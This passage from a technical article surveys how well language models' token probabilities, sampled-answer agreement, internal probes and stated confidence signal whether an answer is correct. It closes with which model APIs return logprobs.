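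Newer evidence comes mostly from open models, whose base versions anyone can test. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six models on MMLU. They ran each post-trained model twice, once with a plain prompt and once in the chat format, which marks the user's and assistant's turns.

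| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained, chat format | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, plain prompt | ECE, post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
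| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

All six models became more accurate but worse calibrated. Their average calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.19 with the plain prompt and to 0.22 in the chat format, so most of the increase came from the training, not the format. The error rose less in the larger model of each family. The largest commercial models might therefore have smaller errors, but three pairs of models are weak evidence for that.

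The chat format matters more when a model judges an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn. P(True) was 15.8 percentage points higher on average when the answer was in the assistant's turn. Moving the answer to the user's turn, which requires no retraining, reduced the calibration error by 9.8 points on average, with reductions ranging from 0.2 points for Qwen3 4B to 25.2 for Gemma 3 4B.

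The evidence is less clear on which part of post-training harms calibration. The first step is usually supervised instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. This step still uses the log loss, so Nakkiran and colleagues' theory gives no reason to expect harm. In their comparison of three models built on Mistral 7B, the base and instruction-tuned models were better calibrated than the third, which had also learned from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. But *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports visible overconfidence on MMLU after instruction tuning, whichever set of example conversations the developers used. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) extends the finding to other languages.

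These results may be compatible. The log loss encourages accurate probabilities on text like the training text, and exam questions are not much like the polished conversations used for tuning. Both papers on instruction tuning suggest a related cause, that the model's internal representations of different prompts become less varied. Both recommend label smoothing as a remedy. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the next token in the example towards 1, while label smoothing aims for, say, 0.9 and spreads the rest over the vocabulary. Label smoothing reduced calibration error with little loss of accuracy.

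### When one temperature is enough

If a model is overconfident by a similar amount everywhere, dividing its logits by a single temperature above 1 can fix most of the problem. Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected their chat models' overconfidence and worked fairly well across several tests. They cautioned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature can correct.

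Later results are mixed. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports a calibration error of 0.195 for a preference-trained model. Temperature scaling reduced this to 0.113, while further training with a penalty for miscalibration reduced it to 0.024. Training on that penalty alone brought the error close to zero, but accuracy fell to 25%, no better than random guessing, and the model's confidence became the same kind of useless constant score described in the first section.

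Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested free-text answers. The companies behind most of these models didn't provide token probabilities, so they estimated each answer's probability from ten samples. These are the calibration errors before and after temperature scaling:

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ (science exams) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.140 → 0.097 | 0.256 → 0.180 | 0.451 → 0.317 |
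| GPT-4 | 0.078 → 0.067 | 0.219 → 0.165 | 0.445 → 0.334 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 → 0.124 | 0.266 → 0.189 | 0.405 → 0.361 |

Temperature scaling helped in every case but left large errors, especially on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions. The sampling probably explains part of the remaining error, because when all ten samples agree, the estimated probability is 1 and no temperature can lower it. The models are also old, so the table is better evidence about the method than about current chatbots.

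Different tasks may also need different temperatures. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.95 on two sets of yes-or-no questions, but is right 80% of the time on trivia and 60% on law. Matching its confidence to its accuracy takes a temperature of about 2.1 for trivia and about 7.3 for law. A developer who fits the temperature on trivia and applies it to law will report 80% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time. If the model were right on only 40% of a third set, no temperature would work, because the preferred answer to a yes-or-no question always keeps a probability of at least 50%.

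*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) calls poor transfer between datasets a significant drawback of post-hoc temperature scaling, and proposes adjusting the temperature and the model together during training. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) fits new settings for each model and dataset, and argues that this is practical and takes little computation. That seems right for a company that uses a model for one narrow task and has a few hundred labeled answers, but a general chatbot gets questions of every kind and has no labeled set for most of them.

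Some researchers have tried to predict the right temperature instead. *Thermometer* (2024) trains a separate model to predict one for each task, and calibration improved with more training tasks. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) sets the temperature for each token, because RLHF affects calibration unevenly. Both methods need access to the language model's logits.

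### One answer from a reasoning model

Even perfect calibration of each token wouldn't make the final answer of a reasoning model easy to interpret. The model first writes its reasoning r and then an answer. The probability that it writes a particular r and then answers A is P(r) × P(A | r). A run can follow only one line of reasoning, so these probabilities add up:

P(A) = Σ P(r) × P(A | r)

Here the sum runs over every possible reasoning text, and all the probabilities also depend on the question. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) uses the same formula to explain why reasoning helps. An answer that is hard to predict from the question alone may be easy to predict once the reasoning is included. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that nobody can compute the full sum because there are too many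 possible texts. But running the model several times and averaging P(A | r) over the runs estimates the sum.

Suppose that six of ten runs end in A and four in B, and that the final token has a probability of 0.99 in each run. In the four runs that end in B, A can have at most 0.01. The estimate is therefore at most

P(A) ≈ (6 × 0.99 + 4 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.598

A single run gives a probability of 0.99 to whichever answer it reaches, A or B, although the model answers A in only about 60% of runs. That 60% is a rough estimate from ten runs, and the true rate could easily be 45% or 75%. A true rate of 99% is very unlikely, because four or more runs out of ten would then give another answer only about twice in a million sets of ten runs.

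The 0.99 is a correct next-token probability, because if the reasoning ends with "so the answer must be A", the next token is almost certain to be A. "Aldrin" was nearly certain after "Buzz" for the same reason, but there the reader could look back at the first name. When a company hides the reasoning, the logprobs of the visible answer begin after the reasoning has reached A. They show how predictable the answer was given the hidden text, plus some uncertainty about wording. They look the same whether other runs would have all agreed or split six to four, so the user has to ask the question several more times to find out. Some companies don't return logprobs for their reasoning models at all.

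The 60% isn't necessarily the chance that A is correct either. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question from many open models and used the share of the most common answer as the confidence. Base models that answered directly were usually well calibrated, but they became underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned first. On school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, even when it appeared in far fewer than 50 samples. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on the school problems, but overconfident on harder ones. So confidence in an answer can be too high within a single run even when it is too low as measured by agreement between runs.

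Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested how reasoning affects token probabilities in models that answer questions about pictures. They used four open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and four sets of questions, including visual mathematics and recognising breeds of pets. Without reasoning, the probabilities of the answer tokens were often the best way to rank right answers above wrong ones. When the prompt asked the models to reason first, accuracy usually rose but the ranking got substantially worse. The decline was larger in a version of Qwen3-VL 8B trained to reason. In one example, the right answer was 2 inches, but as the model reasoned towards its wrong answer of 3 inches, the probability it gave that answer rose sharply.

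Longer reasoning generally went with lower confidence, so length alone can't explain the increase. Welch and colleagues attribute it to the reasoning revealing the answer before the model states it, and their experiments masking parts of the reasoning supported this. Averaging the token scores of ten runs didn't solve the problem. In the example with A and B, every run has an uncertainty of −log 0.99, or about 0.01, so the average is also about 0.01 even though the runs are split between A and B. Detecting the split requires comparing the answers themselves, and agreement between answers stayed reliable in their tests.

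### Confidence within the reasoning

The tokens of the reasoning may still show where a run was in doubt. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, found that they can help to choose between runs. For each token, their method, DeepConf, takes the k most likely candidates and computes

C = −(1/k) Σ log pⱼ

A higher C means more confidence, despite the minus sign in the formula. When two candidates each have a probability of 0.5, C is 0.69. When their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, C is 2.31, because the unlikely candidate has a very low logprob. Unlike an ordinary logprob, C doesn't depend on which token the software draws.

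Averaging C over a whole run can hide a short stretch of low confidence among thousands of routine tokens. Fu and colleagues therefore also averaged C over just the lowest-confidence tenth of the stretches in each run, and over just the last 2,048 tokens. On 30 problems from HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition, with 4,096 runs per problem, both scores separated right runs from wrong ones better than the overall average.

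They then chose each answer by a vote among 512 runs. In one version, they counted only the 10% of runs with the highest confidence at the end, and weighted each vote by that confidence. These were some of the accuracies:

| Model and test | One run | Majority of 512 | Most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
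| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 80.6% | 85.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Voting with only the most confident runs beat a simple majority vote in 11 of the 14 combinations of model and test, although some gains were tiny. HMMT has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so gpt-oss-120b's loss there is about one problem and DeepSeek-8B's gain is about four. Weighting all 512 votes by average confidence changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points, so the improvement came from measuring confidence over part of each run and discarding most of the runs.

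DeepConf can also stop a run early when the run's confidence drops below a level set from 16 earlier runs on the same problem. This cut the number of tokens generated by up to 84.7%.

This is good evidence that token probabilities carry information about reasoning. It doesn't contradict the results of Welch and colleagues, because DeepConf scores long stretches of reasoning instead of the final answer and only has to rank runs on the same problem. A value of C isn't a probability of being right, and a customer can't compute it if the company hides the reasoning.

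Token probabilities were also informative in smaller experiments. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) reports consistently lower token entropy for right answers than for wrong ones on tasks with fixed options, such as algebra questions and yes-or-no puzzles about whether a coin is still heads up after some people flip it and others don't. But researchers don't agree on which part of the reasoning to use. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) averages over only the least probable tenth of the tokens, because most of the others are generic. *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026) compares the first and last parts of a response, and its title suggests that the beginning is more useful, whereas DeepConf did well with the end. The best part to use may depend on the model and task.

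Another approach carries early doubt forward. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a score that mixes the confidence qᵢ of each step with the score so far:

pᵢ = δqᵢ + (1 − δ)pᵢ₋₁

If δ is 0.5 and three steps have confidences of 0.40, 0.99 and 0.99, the score goes from 0.40 to 0.70 and then 0.84, while the last step alone would give 0.99. But with this δ, each new step halves the weight of everything before it, so after ten confident steps the early doubt would barely affect the score.

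*STEP* (2026) instead tracks the probability of the model's final answer during the reasoning. It applies to questions with fixed options, cutting the finished reasoning after each step and measuring how likely the model would be to give that answer at that point. In the example with ten runs, one run might give A a probability of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.99 after successive steps, while another gives it 0.95 from the start. Both finish at 0.99, but the earlier values show that the first run depended on its last step. The method generates no extra text and adds only one short calculation per step, but it needs the reasoning and the probabilities.

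### Training a token to report confidence

Reinforcement learning need not ignore calibration. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) asks the model to state a confidence c as well as an answer, and subtracts the squared error of c from the reward. In the earlier example, where A is right 70% of the time, answering A then earns an average of

0.7 − [0.7(1 − c)² + 0.3c²]

The expected reward is highest at c = 0.7, where it is 0.49. Answering B with its best confidence, 0.3, gives only 0.09. The model therefore does best by choosing the likelier answer and reporting its true probability. In practice this method may reduce accuracy, since Ma, Wen and colleagues found that it improved calibration on AIME 2024 but led to fewer correct answers than the ordinary reward.

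*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) uses token probabilities for the same purpose. Its method, CREDO, sets aside two tokens that the model doesn't need for ordinary text. The confidence score is the probability of one token divided by the total for both. These probabilities come from a softmax like any other token probabilities, but training adjusts the score directly to match whether answers are right instead of to predict the next word. In tests on mathematics and code, CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods compared. Only somebody who can train the model can add such a score.

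## How token probabilities compare with other signals of uncertainty

Token probabilities take almost no extra computation, because the model calculates them anyway, but they depend on wording and can be close to 1 at the end of doubtful reasoning. A developer who wants a better score can ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers, train a small classifier on the model's internal calculations, or ask the model how confident it is. These methods need different kinds of access to the model, and some take ten times as much computation. Researchers haven't agreed on which is best. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, calls the research on language models "fast-growing and still largely heuristic".

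### Agreement between sampled answers

A model that gives different answers to a question with one right answer must be wrong some of the time. The simplest measure of agreement, called self-consistency, is the share of samples that give the most common answer. It needs only the model's text, so anyone can compute it for any chatbot. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes repeated sampling over a longer period. Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand, and found a handful of clear inconsistencies. Over ten weeks, though, an answer can also change because the company has updated the chatbot or because the facts have changed.

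Counting is easy when the answer is a letter or a number. With free text, somebody has to decide which answers mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, automated this decision. Suppose a model answers ten times, in ten different wordings, when the old bridge opened. Six answers give 1932, three give 1923 and one gives 1933. A second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. The program then computes the entropy over the groups, where P(c) is the share of answers in group c:

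H = −Σ P(c) log P(c) = −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.90

With natural logarithms, semantic entropy is measured in nats. It would be 0 if all ten answers gave the same year and 2.30 if they gave ten different years. Entropy over the exact wordings would be 2.30 here, the same as if every answer gave a different year. Semantic entropy also uses more information than self-consistency, which is 0.6 whether or not the other four answers agree with each other. Semantic entropy is 0.67 if those four agree and 1.23 if they give four different years.

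This version needs only text. With logprobs, the program can instead weight each answer by its probability, adjusted for length, and rescale the group totals so they add up to 1. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well, so logprobs add little once a developer has generated ten answers.

Grouping the answers also takes computation. The program compares each new answer with one member of each existing group, in both directions. This takes 18 checks if all ten answers agree and up to 90 if they all differ. A small model can do the checks, although Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5.

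Semantic entropy was tested on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which answered in single sentences. The five question sets covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and school mathematics. Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), the probability that the model assigns to "true" when judging its own answer, and 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings.

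These models are now old, and the comparison left out the logprobs of a single answer, which take the least compute. Entropy over wordings requires ten answers, as semantic entropy does, so the result doesn't show that semantic entropy beats them. In the tests of PRO described earlier, Nguyen and colleagues found that the plain sum of one answer's logprobs beat semantic entropy. But they produced the ten answers with diverse beam search, which looks for probable answers that differ from each other. Some of the variety therefore came from the search method rather than the model's uncertainty, which probably put semantic entropy at a disadvantage.

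Grouping by meaning can also go wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when BSkyB's digital service launched, some answers were 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The year alone doesn't imply the full date, so the program put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

Checking longer texts takes much more computation. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. This took at least 450 extra answers. The method did better than P(True) overall, though P(True) did slightly better once both had rejected the most doubtful fifth of the claims.

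### Probes of the model's internal states

Before a model produces logits, each of its layers computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers, for each token. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether an answer is right. To build one, a developer runs the model on questions with known answers, saves the hidden states, marks each of the model's answers right or wrong, and trains the classifier to predict those marks. The classifier can be a logistic regression, like the last step in Watson's confidence score.

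A trained probe needs no extra text from the model, so running it takes little more compute than getting a logprob. But the developer needs access to the model's weights and a set of graded answers. P(IK), described earlier, is a related method that takes more compute because it retrains the model itself.

Zhou and colleagues compared probes with token scores on three open models. One probe used the hidden state of the answer's last token, and another averaged the hidden states of several tokens, chosen partly by how uncertain the model was at each. The AUROC values below are averages over the three models.

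| Signal | TriviaQA | Mathematics | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean logprob | 0.785 | 0.692 | 0.578 |
| P(True) | 0.680 | 0.693 | 0.555 |
| Probe, last token | 0.787 | 0.776 | 0.743 |
| Probe, average of several tokens | 0.790 | 0.773 | 0.743 |

On trivia, the probes barely beat the mean log-probability, which needs no training. They were clearly better on mathematics and much better on the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA. Zhou and colleagues recommend averaging several tokens, but across all three models this did no better than using the last token.

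A probe's performance can depend on which layer it reads. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. The AUROC was 0.619 with the first layer, 0.837 with a middle layer and 0.805 with the last. The entropy of the model's token probabilities scored 0.701 in the same tests.

Probes are limited by the particular questions they learn from. The probe that Farquhar and colleagues tested averaged only 0.687, and it did worse when its training and test questions came from different datasets. If the probes tested on TruthfulQA were trained on similar questions, some of their advantage could also come from learning which questions contain a trap. A probe is well suited to a company with thousands of marked answers to its customers' usual questions, but not to a general chatbot.

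Some methods use hidden states without needing labelled answers, though they still require access to the model's weights. *Circe* (2026) lists one that measures how similar the hidden states of several sampled answers are, and others that track how the hidden state changes within one response.

### Asking the model for a number

The easiest method for an ordinary user is to ask the model how confident it is. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses a second prompt to show the model the question and its full response, and asks for a score from 0 to 100. The verbalised confidence is this score divided by 100. The method needs only text and one short extra call, or no extra call if the model writes the number along with its answer.

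Tian and colleagues made the best-known case for verbalised confidence in 2023, when they found that it often cut a chat model's expected calibration error by about half, relative to the probabilities of its answers. But they estimated most of those probabilities from agreement among ten sampled answers, so the study mostly didn't compare verbalised confidence with token log-probabilities.

Tian and colleagues also asked models for several guesses with a confidence for each, which makes a model consider alternatives before stating its confidence. *A Calibrated Reflection Approach for Enhancing Confidence Estimation in LLMs* (2026) still uses this method as a baseline, with two or four guesses.

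Results since then depend heavily on the model. Gemma 3 4B gave its highest confidence to 97.7% of its answers, and the AUROC was 0.554, little better than chance. Reasoning models do better. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open ones with 8 to 30 billion parameters on 17 tasks. They compared verbalised confidence, agreement between runs, and an equal mix of the two:

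combined score = 0.5 × agreement + 0.5 × average stated confidence

The average covers only the runs that gave the most common answer. These are the AUROC values:

| Score | Mathematics | Science and technology | Humanities, law and business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 run | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 runs | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 2 runs | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
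| Agreement, 8 runs | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined, 2 runs | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined, 8 runs | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Two runs with the combined score beat eight runs with either score alone. With two runs, agreement can only be 1 or 0.5, so it can't separate the many questions on which both runs agree. Suppose both runs agree on one question with stated confidences of 90 and 70, and on another with 60 and 50. Agreement is 1 for both questions, but the combined scores are 0.90 and 0.775.

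This saving matters because a reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens before each answer. Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens per run.

Verbalised confidence scored higher on average than agreement between runs at every number of runs tested, but not on every task. On law questions, agreement between eight runs scored 0.668 and verbalised confidence 0.594. Agreement also scored higher on the AIME mathematics competition, at 0.900 to 0.817, although that test has only 60 problems.

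### Training better stated confidence

A stated confidence is text, so a company can train it. The previous section described a reward that subtracts the squared error of the stated number. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) presents another training method, CalibSFT, and tests whether its benefits carry over to other ways of measuring confidence.

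One of these ways combines stated confidence with token probabilities. The model gives its confidence as a digit d from 0 to 9, where 7 means between 70% and 80%. Instead of using only the digit that the model writes, the software averages over all ten:

c = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

If the model gives 9 a probability of 0.6, 7 a probability of 0.3 and 5 a probability of 0.1, then c is 0.85. Someone who saw only the text would most often see a 9, which represents a confidence of about 95%.

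On questions like those in training, CalibSFT raised the AUROC of this score from 0.836 to 0.877. On unfamiliar questions, the Brier score fell from 0.312 to 0.228. Always guessing 0.5 would score 0.25, so the confidence went from worse than that guess to slightly better. When the researchers averaged the stated confidence of the runs that agreed, the calibration error on unfamiliar questions fell from 0.305 to 0.182. Training clearly helps, but the results on unfamiliar questions are still poor.

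Training can also fail if the examples include too few low confidence scores. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes an attempt to teach Gemma 3 4B to state how consistent ten of its sampled answers would be, so that users could get this estimate without generating all ten. But nearly all the training targets were high, so the model could fit them by stating 95% for every question.

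### Results on the same questions

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the broadest recent comparisons, covering 21 methods. The table below gives some of its AUROC values on TriviaQA and what each method needs. It also lists the requirements of a trained probe, which the paper didn't test. Deg measures agreement by averaging how similar the sampled answers are to each other, instead of sorting them into groups.

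| Signal | Access needed | Model calls | Qwen3-4B, short answer | Qwen3-4B, reasoning first | Llama 3.2 3B, short answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of logprobs | Logprobs | 1 | 0.847 | 0.654 | 0.597 |
| Perplexity | Logprobs | 1 | 0.821 | 0.638 | 0.606 |
| P(True) | Logprobs | 2 | 0.858 | 0.695 | 0.487 |
| Stated confidence | Text | 1 or 2 | 0.731 | 0.741 | 0.518 |
| Semantic entropy | Text; logprobs optional | Often 10, plus comparisons | 0.753 | 0.862 | 0.814 |
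| Deg | Text | Several, plus comparisons | 0.757 | 0.882 | 0.836 |
| Probe | Weights and marked answers | 1, after training | – | – | – |

For Qwen3-4B's short answers, the sum of token log-probabilities beat semantic entropy by 0.094 with a fraction of the computation. For Llama 3.2 3B, semantic entropy did better by 0.217 on the same kind of questions. The cause isn't clear. Llama's wording may have varied more, which would lower the probability of any one wording of a right answer without affecting its meaning. A developer can't assume that a score that works on one model will work on another.

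When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, the score for the sum of logprobs fell from 0.847 to 0.654, while the score for semantic entropy rose from 0.753 to 0.862. Welch and colleagues found the same pattern in models that answer questions about pictures. The two columns aren't perfectly comparable, because reasoning also changes which questions a model gets wrong. But within the reasoning column, both measures of agreement scored more than 0.2 higher than the sum of logprobs.

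Results on mathematics were similar. On GSM8K, with reasoning, Qwen3-4B's sum of logprobs scored 0.664 and Deg scored 0.872. BSDetector, which combines agreement between sampled answers with the model's assessment of its own answer, scored highest at 0.930. This supports Del and colleagues' finding that these two signals work well together.

Semantic entropy scored 0.735 on these problems, while a count of the groups of answers scored 0.860. Ou and colleagues classify semantic entropy as a method that uses token probabilities, which the count ignores. The probabilities may therefore have lowered the score, perhaps because the probability of a long solution depends on many choices of wording.

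Measuring agreement between sampled answers doesn't always help. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, neither the sum of logprobs nor semantic entropy beat chance when Qwen3-4B wrote code without reasoning. They scored 0.475 and 0.471, while stated confidence scored 0.658. The margins of error are about 0.05, so small differences between methods mean little. Semantic entropy requires grouping answers by meaning, which is hard for code because two correct programs can look very different.

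Ou and colleagues also ranked the methods for answers without reasoning, averaging seven measures over the Qwen and Llama models. Deg and a closely related method came first, followed by the sum of logprobs. P(True) and stated confidence were in the next group. The sum of logprobs did well for a score that needs only one answer. This fits Zhou and colleagues' trivia tests, where the mean logprob was almost as good as a probe.

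Token scores take little compute and are a reasonable first choice for short factual answers, if a developer checks them on the model in question. They are less reliable than other signals on reasoning and, as in the LM-Polygraph comparison, on long outputs.

### Errors that the model repeats

All these comparisons include errors that most of the methods can't catch. If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital in all ten samples, its semantic entropy is zero. The probability of "Sydney" must be high for that to happen so often, and the model will probably state high confidence too.

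Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect errors that change from one sample to the next, which they call confabulations. Their example is a model that sometimes correctly names KRAS G12C as the target of the drug sotorasib and at other times says KRAS G12D. They say the method doesn't help with consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from training data.

Repeated errors limit how well any measure of agreement can do. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and always gives the same answer to each of those. Of its 40 errors, 20 vary between samples and 20 don't. Agreement ranks the varying errors below every right answer, but the repeated errors tie with the right answers. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is

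0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

If a share s of the errors is perfectly consistent, the AUROC can't exceed 1 − s/2. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, so on average, at most 42% of the errors in those tests were perfectly consistent.

The problem may be larger in stronger models. Ou and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest model in their study, with text-only methods. On TriviaQA, Deg had an AUROC of 0.573, and no method exceeded 0.582. Deg would score 0.573 if DeepSeek-V3 repeated all its right answers and about 85% of its wrong ones. A low sampling temperature could also produce such a score, since it makes all answers more alike.

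Ou and colleagues say the methods do better on DeepSeek-V3's trivia answers than on the smaller models' answers, but their average includes measures that rise simply because a model gets more questions right. AUROC doesn't reward accuracy in this way, and it is lower on DeepSeek-V3 than the 0.836 that Deg scored on Llama 3.2 3B.

Gemma 3 4B got 36.5% of one set of 2,000 questions wrong in all ten samples. For some of these questions, the ten wrong answers may have all been different, and checking whether the samples agree would catch those errors. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.999 for ten-sample consistency, but this seems to come from counting how many of the samples were right, which requires the answer key, so it isn't evidence that agreement between samples can find nearly every error.

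The false passages in Zhou and colleagues' experiments also made errors consistent. Often, almost none of the 15 answers sampled for a question were right. Asking again would rarely have produced the right answer, because every run included the same false passage.

Probes are a partial exception, because they learn from answers labeled right or wrong rather than from how often an answer recurs. Their AUROC of 0.743 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.578 for the mean logprob, suggests that they detect some widely repeated falsehoods. But if the people who labeled the training answers believed a myth, a probe would learn to treat it as correct.

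Full Fact found errors of this kind in chatbots the public uses. Some presented outdated information as current, or described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A chatbot can repeat such an answer every day for ten weeks, so finding the mistake requires checking the answer against a source outside the model, such as the current rules.

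## Which products return token probabilities and which have withdrawn them

A developer can build a score from token probabilities only if the company that runs the model returns them. OpenAI did so for most of its models from 2020, and Google later did the same for some of its own. Both have since stopped returning them for important newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 3 series. Both now sell a separate service that returns probabilities for questions with fixed answers. These changes affect developers who call a model from their own programs through an API (application programming interface). The ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps have never given users token probabilities.

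### Coloured words and the first logprobs

One of the first public displays of token probabilities was designed to help people spot generated text, not to show a model's confidence. In 2019, Sebastian Gehrmann, Hendrik Strobelt and Alexander Rush released GLTR, a web page that coloured each word of a text by its rank in a language model's predictions. The ten most likely words were green, the rest of the top hundred yellow, the rest of the top thousand red, and everything else purple. Software that picks likely tokens produces mostly green text, while people choose more surprising words. In the researchers' test, the colours raised people's success at spotting generated text from 54% to 72%.

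GLTR ran a small open model, GPT-2, over whatever text the user pasted in and colored each word by its rank among the model's predictions. A purple word, which GPT-2 had ranked low, therefore suggested that a person had written the text, but was not evidence that the text was false. Ranks also hide differences in confidence, since the most likely token is green whether its probability is 0.99 or 0.05.

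OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out GPT-3, came closer to a confidence display. It could colour each token by the probability GPT-3 had given it, and clicking on a token showed the alternatives. In the Canberra example from the first section, a developer could have clicked on "Canberra" and seen Sydney ranked second. ChatGPT had no such option when it launched in November 2022.

The API for GPT-3 returned the same numbers to programs. OpenAI left them out when it opened its chat models to developers in March 2023, and added them that December. To get them, a developer sets "logprobs" to true and "top_logprobs" to the number of alternatives wanted for each token, at first five at most and later 20. For the headline about the tennis champion, with two alternatives, the relevant part of the response looks like this:

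```
"content": [
  {
    "token": "Art",
    "logprob": -0.028133942,
    "bytes": [65, 114, 116],
    "top_logprobs": [
      {"token": "Art", "logprob": -0.028133942,
       "bytes": [65, 114, 116]},
      {"token": "Sports", "logprob": -4.278134,
       "bytes": [83, 112, 111, 114, 116, 115]}
    ]
  }
]
```

- "content" is a list with one entry for each token of the visible reply. This reply has only one token.
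- "token" is the text of the token, and "logprob" is its log-probability.
- "bytes" gives the codes that a computer uses to store the text. A single emoji can take several tokens, none of which prints properly by itself, so a program has to join the bytes first. In its recipe, OpenAI uses a blue heart to show this.
- "top_logprobs" lists the most likely tokens at that position. If the software happens to draw an unlikely token, that token may be missing from this list, and its logprob appears only in the main entry.

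No field gives a probability for the whole answer, so the developer has to choose how to combine the token probabilities. The recipe mostly avoids this by using only the first token's probability. It suggests filing headlines automatically when the probability is high and sending the others to a person. It also tests an autocomplete that treats a suggestion as safe when its probability is above 95%. Only one of seven unfinished sentences produced a suggestion above that threshold. After "My least favorite TV show is Breaking Bad", gpt-4o-mini gave "because" a probability of 96.61%.

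### Reasoning models and partial support

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 without logprobs. This affected developers gradually, because they could keep using GPT-4o. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer reports having used logprobs to judge how far to trust answers based on retrieved documents. The developer had to remove the setting after switching from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini. Requests for logprobs from such models fail with the message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

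GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, could run with its reasoning turned off, and some logprobs came back. Support was unreliable, though. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, another forum thread, begins with a developer whose requests to GPT-5.2 had worked until a few days earlier. Another user then tried four models:

| Model | Logprob of the written token | One listed token | Two or more listed tokens |
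|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returned | Returned | Returned, up to five |
| GPT-5.2 | Returned | Returned | Server error |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Returned | Returned | Server error |
| GPT-5.4 | Returned | Returned | Server error |

A developer who got only the chosen tokens' log-probabilities could still compute their sum, mean or minimum, but could not compute a margin or an entropy, or rescale the probabilities of four lettered options. If a request set the number of alternatives but left out a second setting, the API reported success but returned no logprobs.

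This looks more like a fault than a decision. The developer got a generic server error with a suggestion to retry, whereas OpenAI has specific messages for models that don't allow logprobs. A user later got 20 alternatives per token from GPT-5.4, though GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

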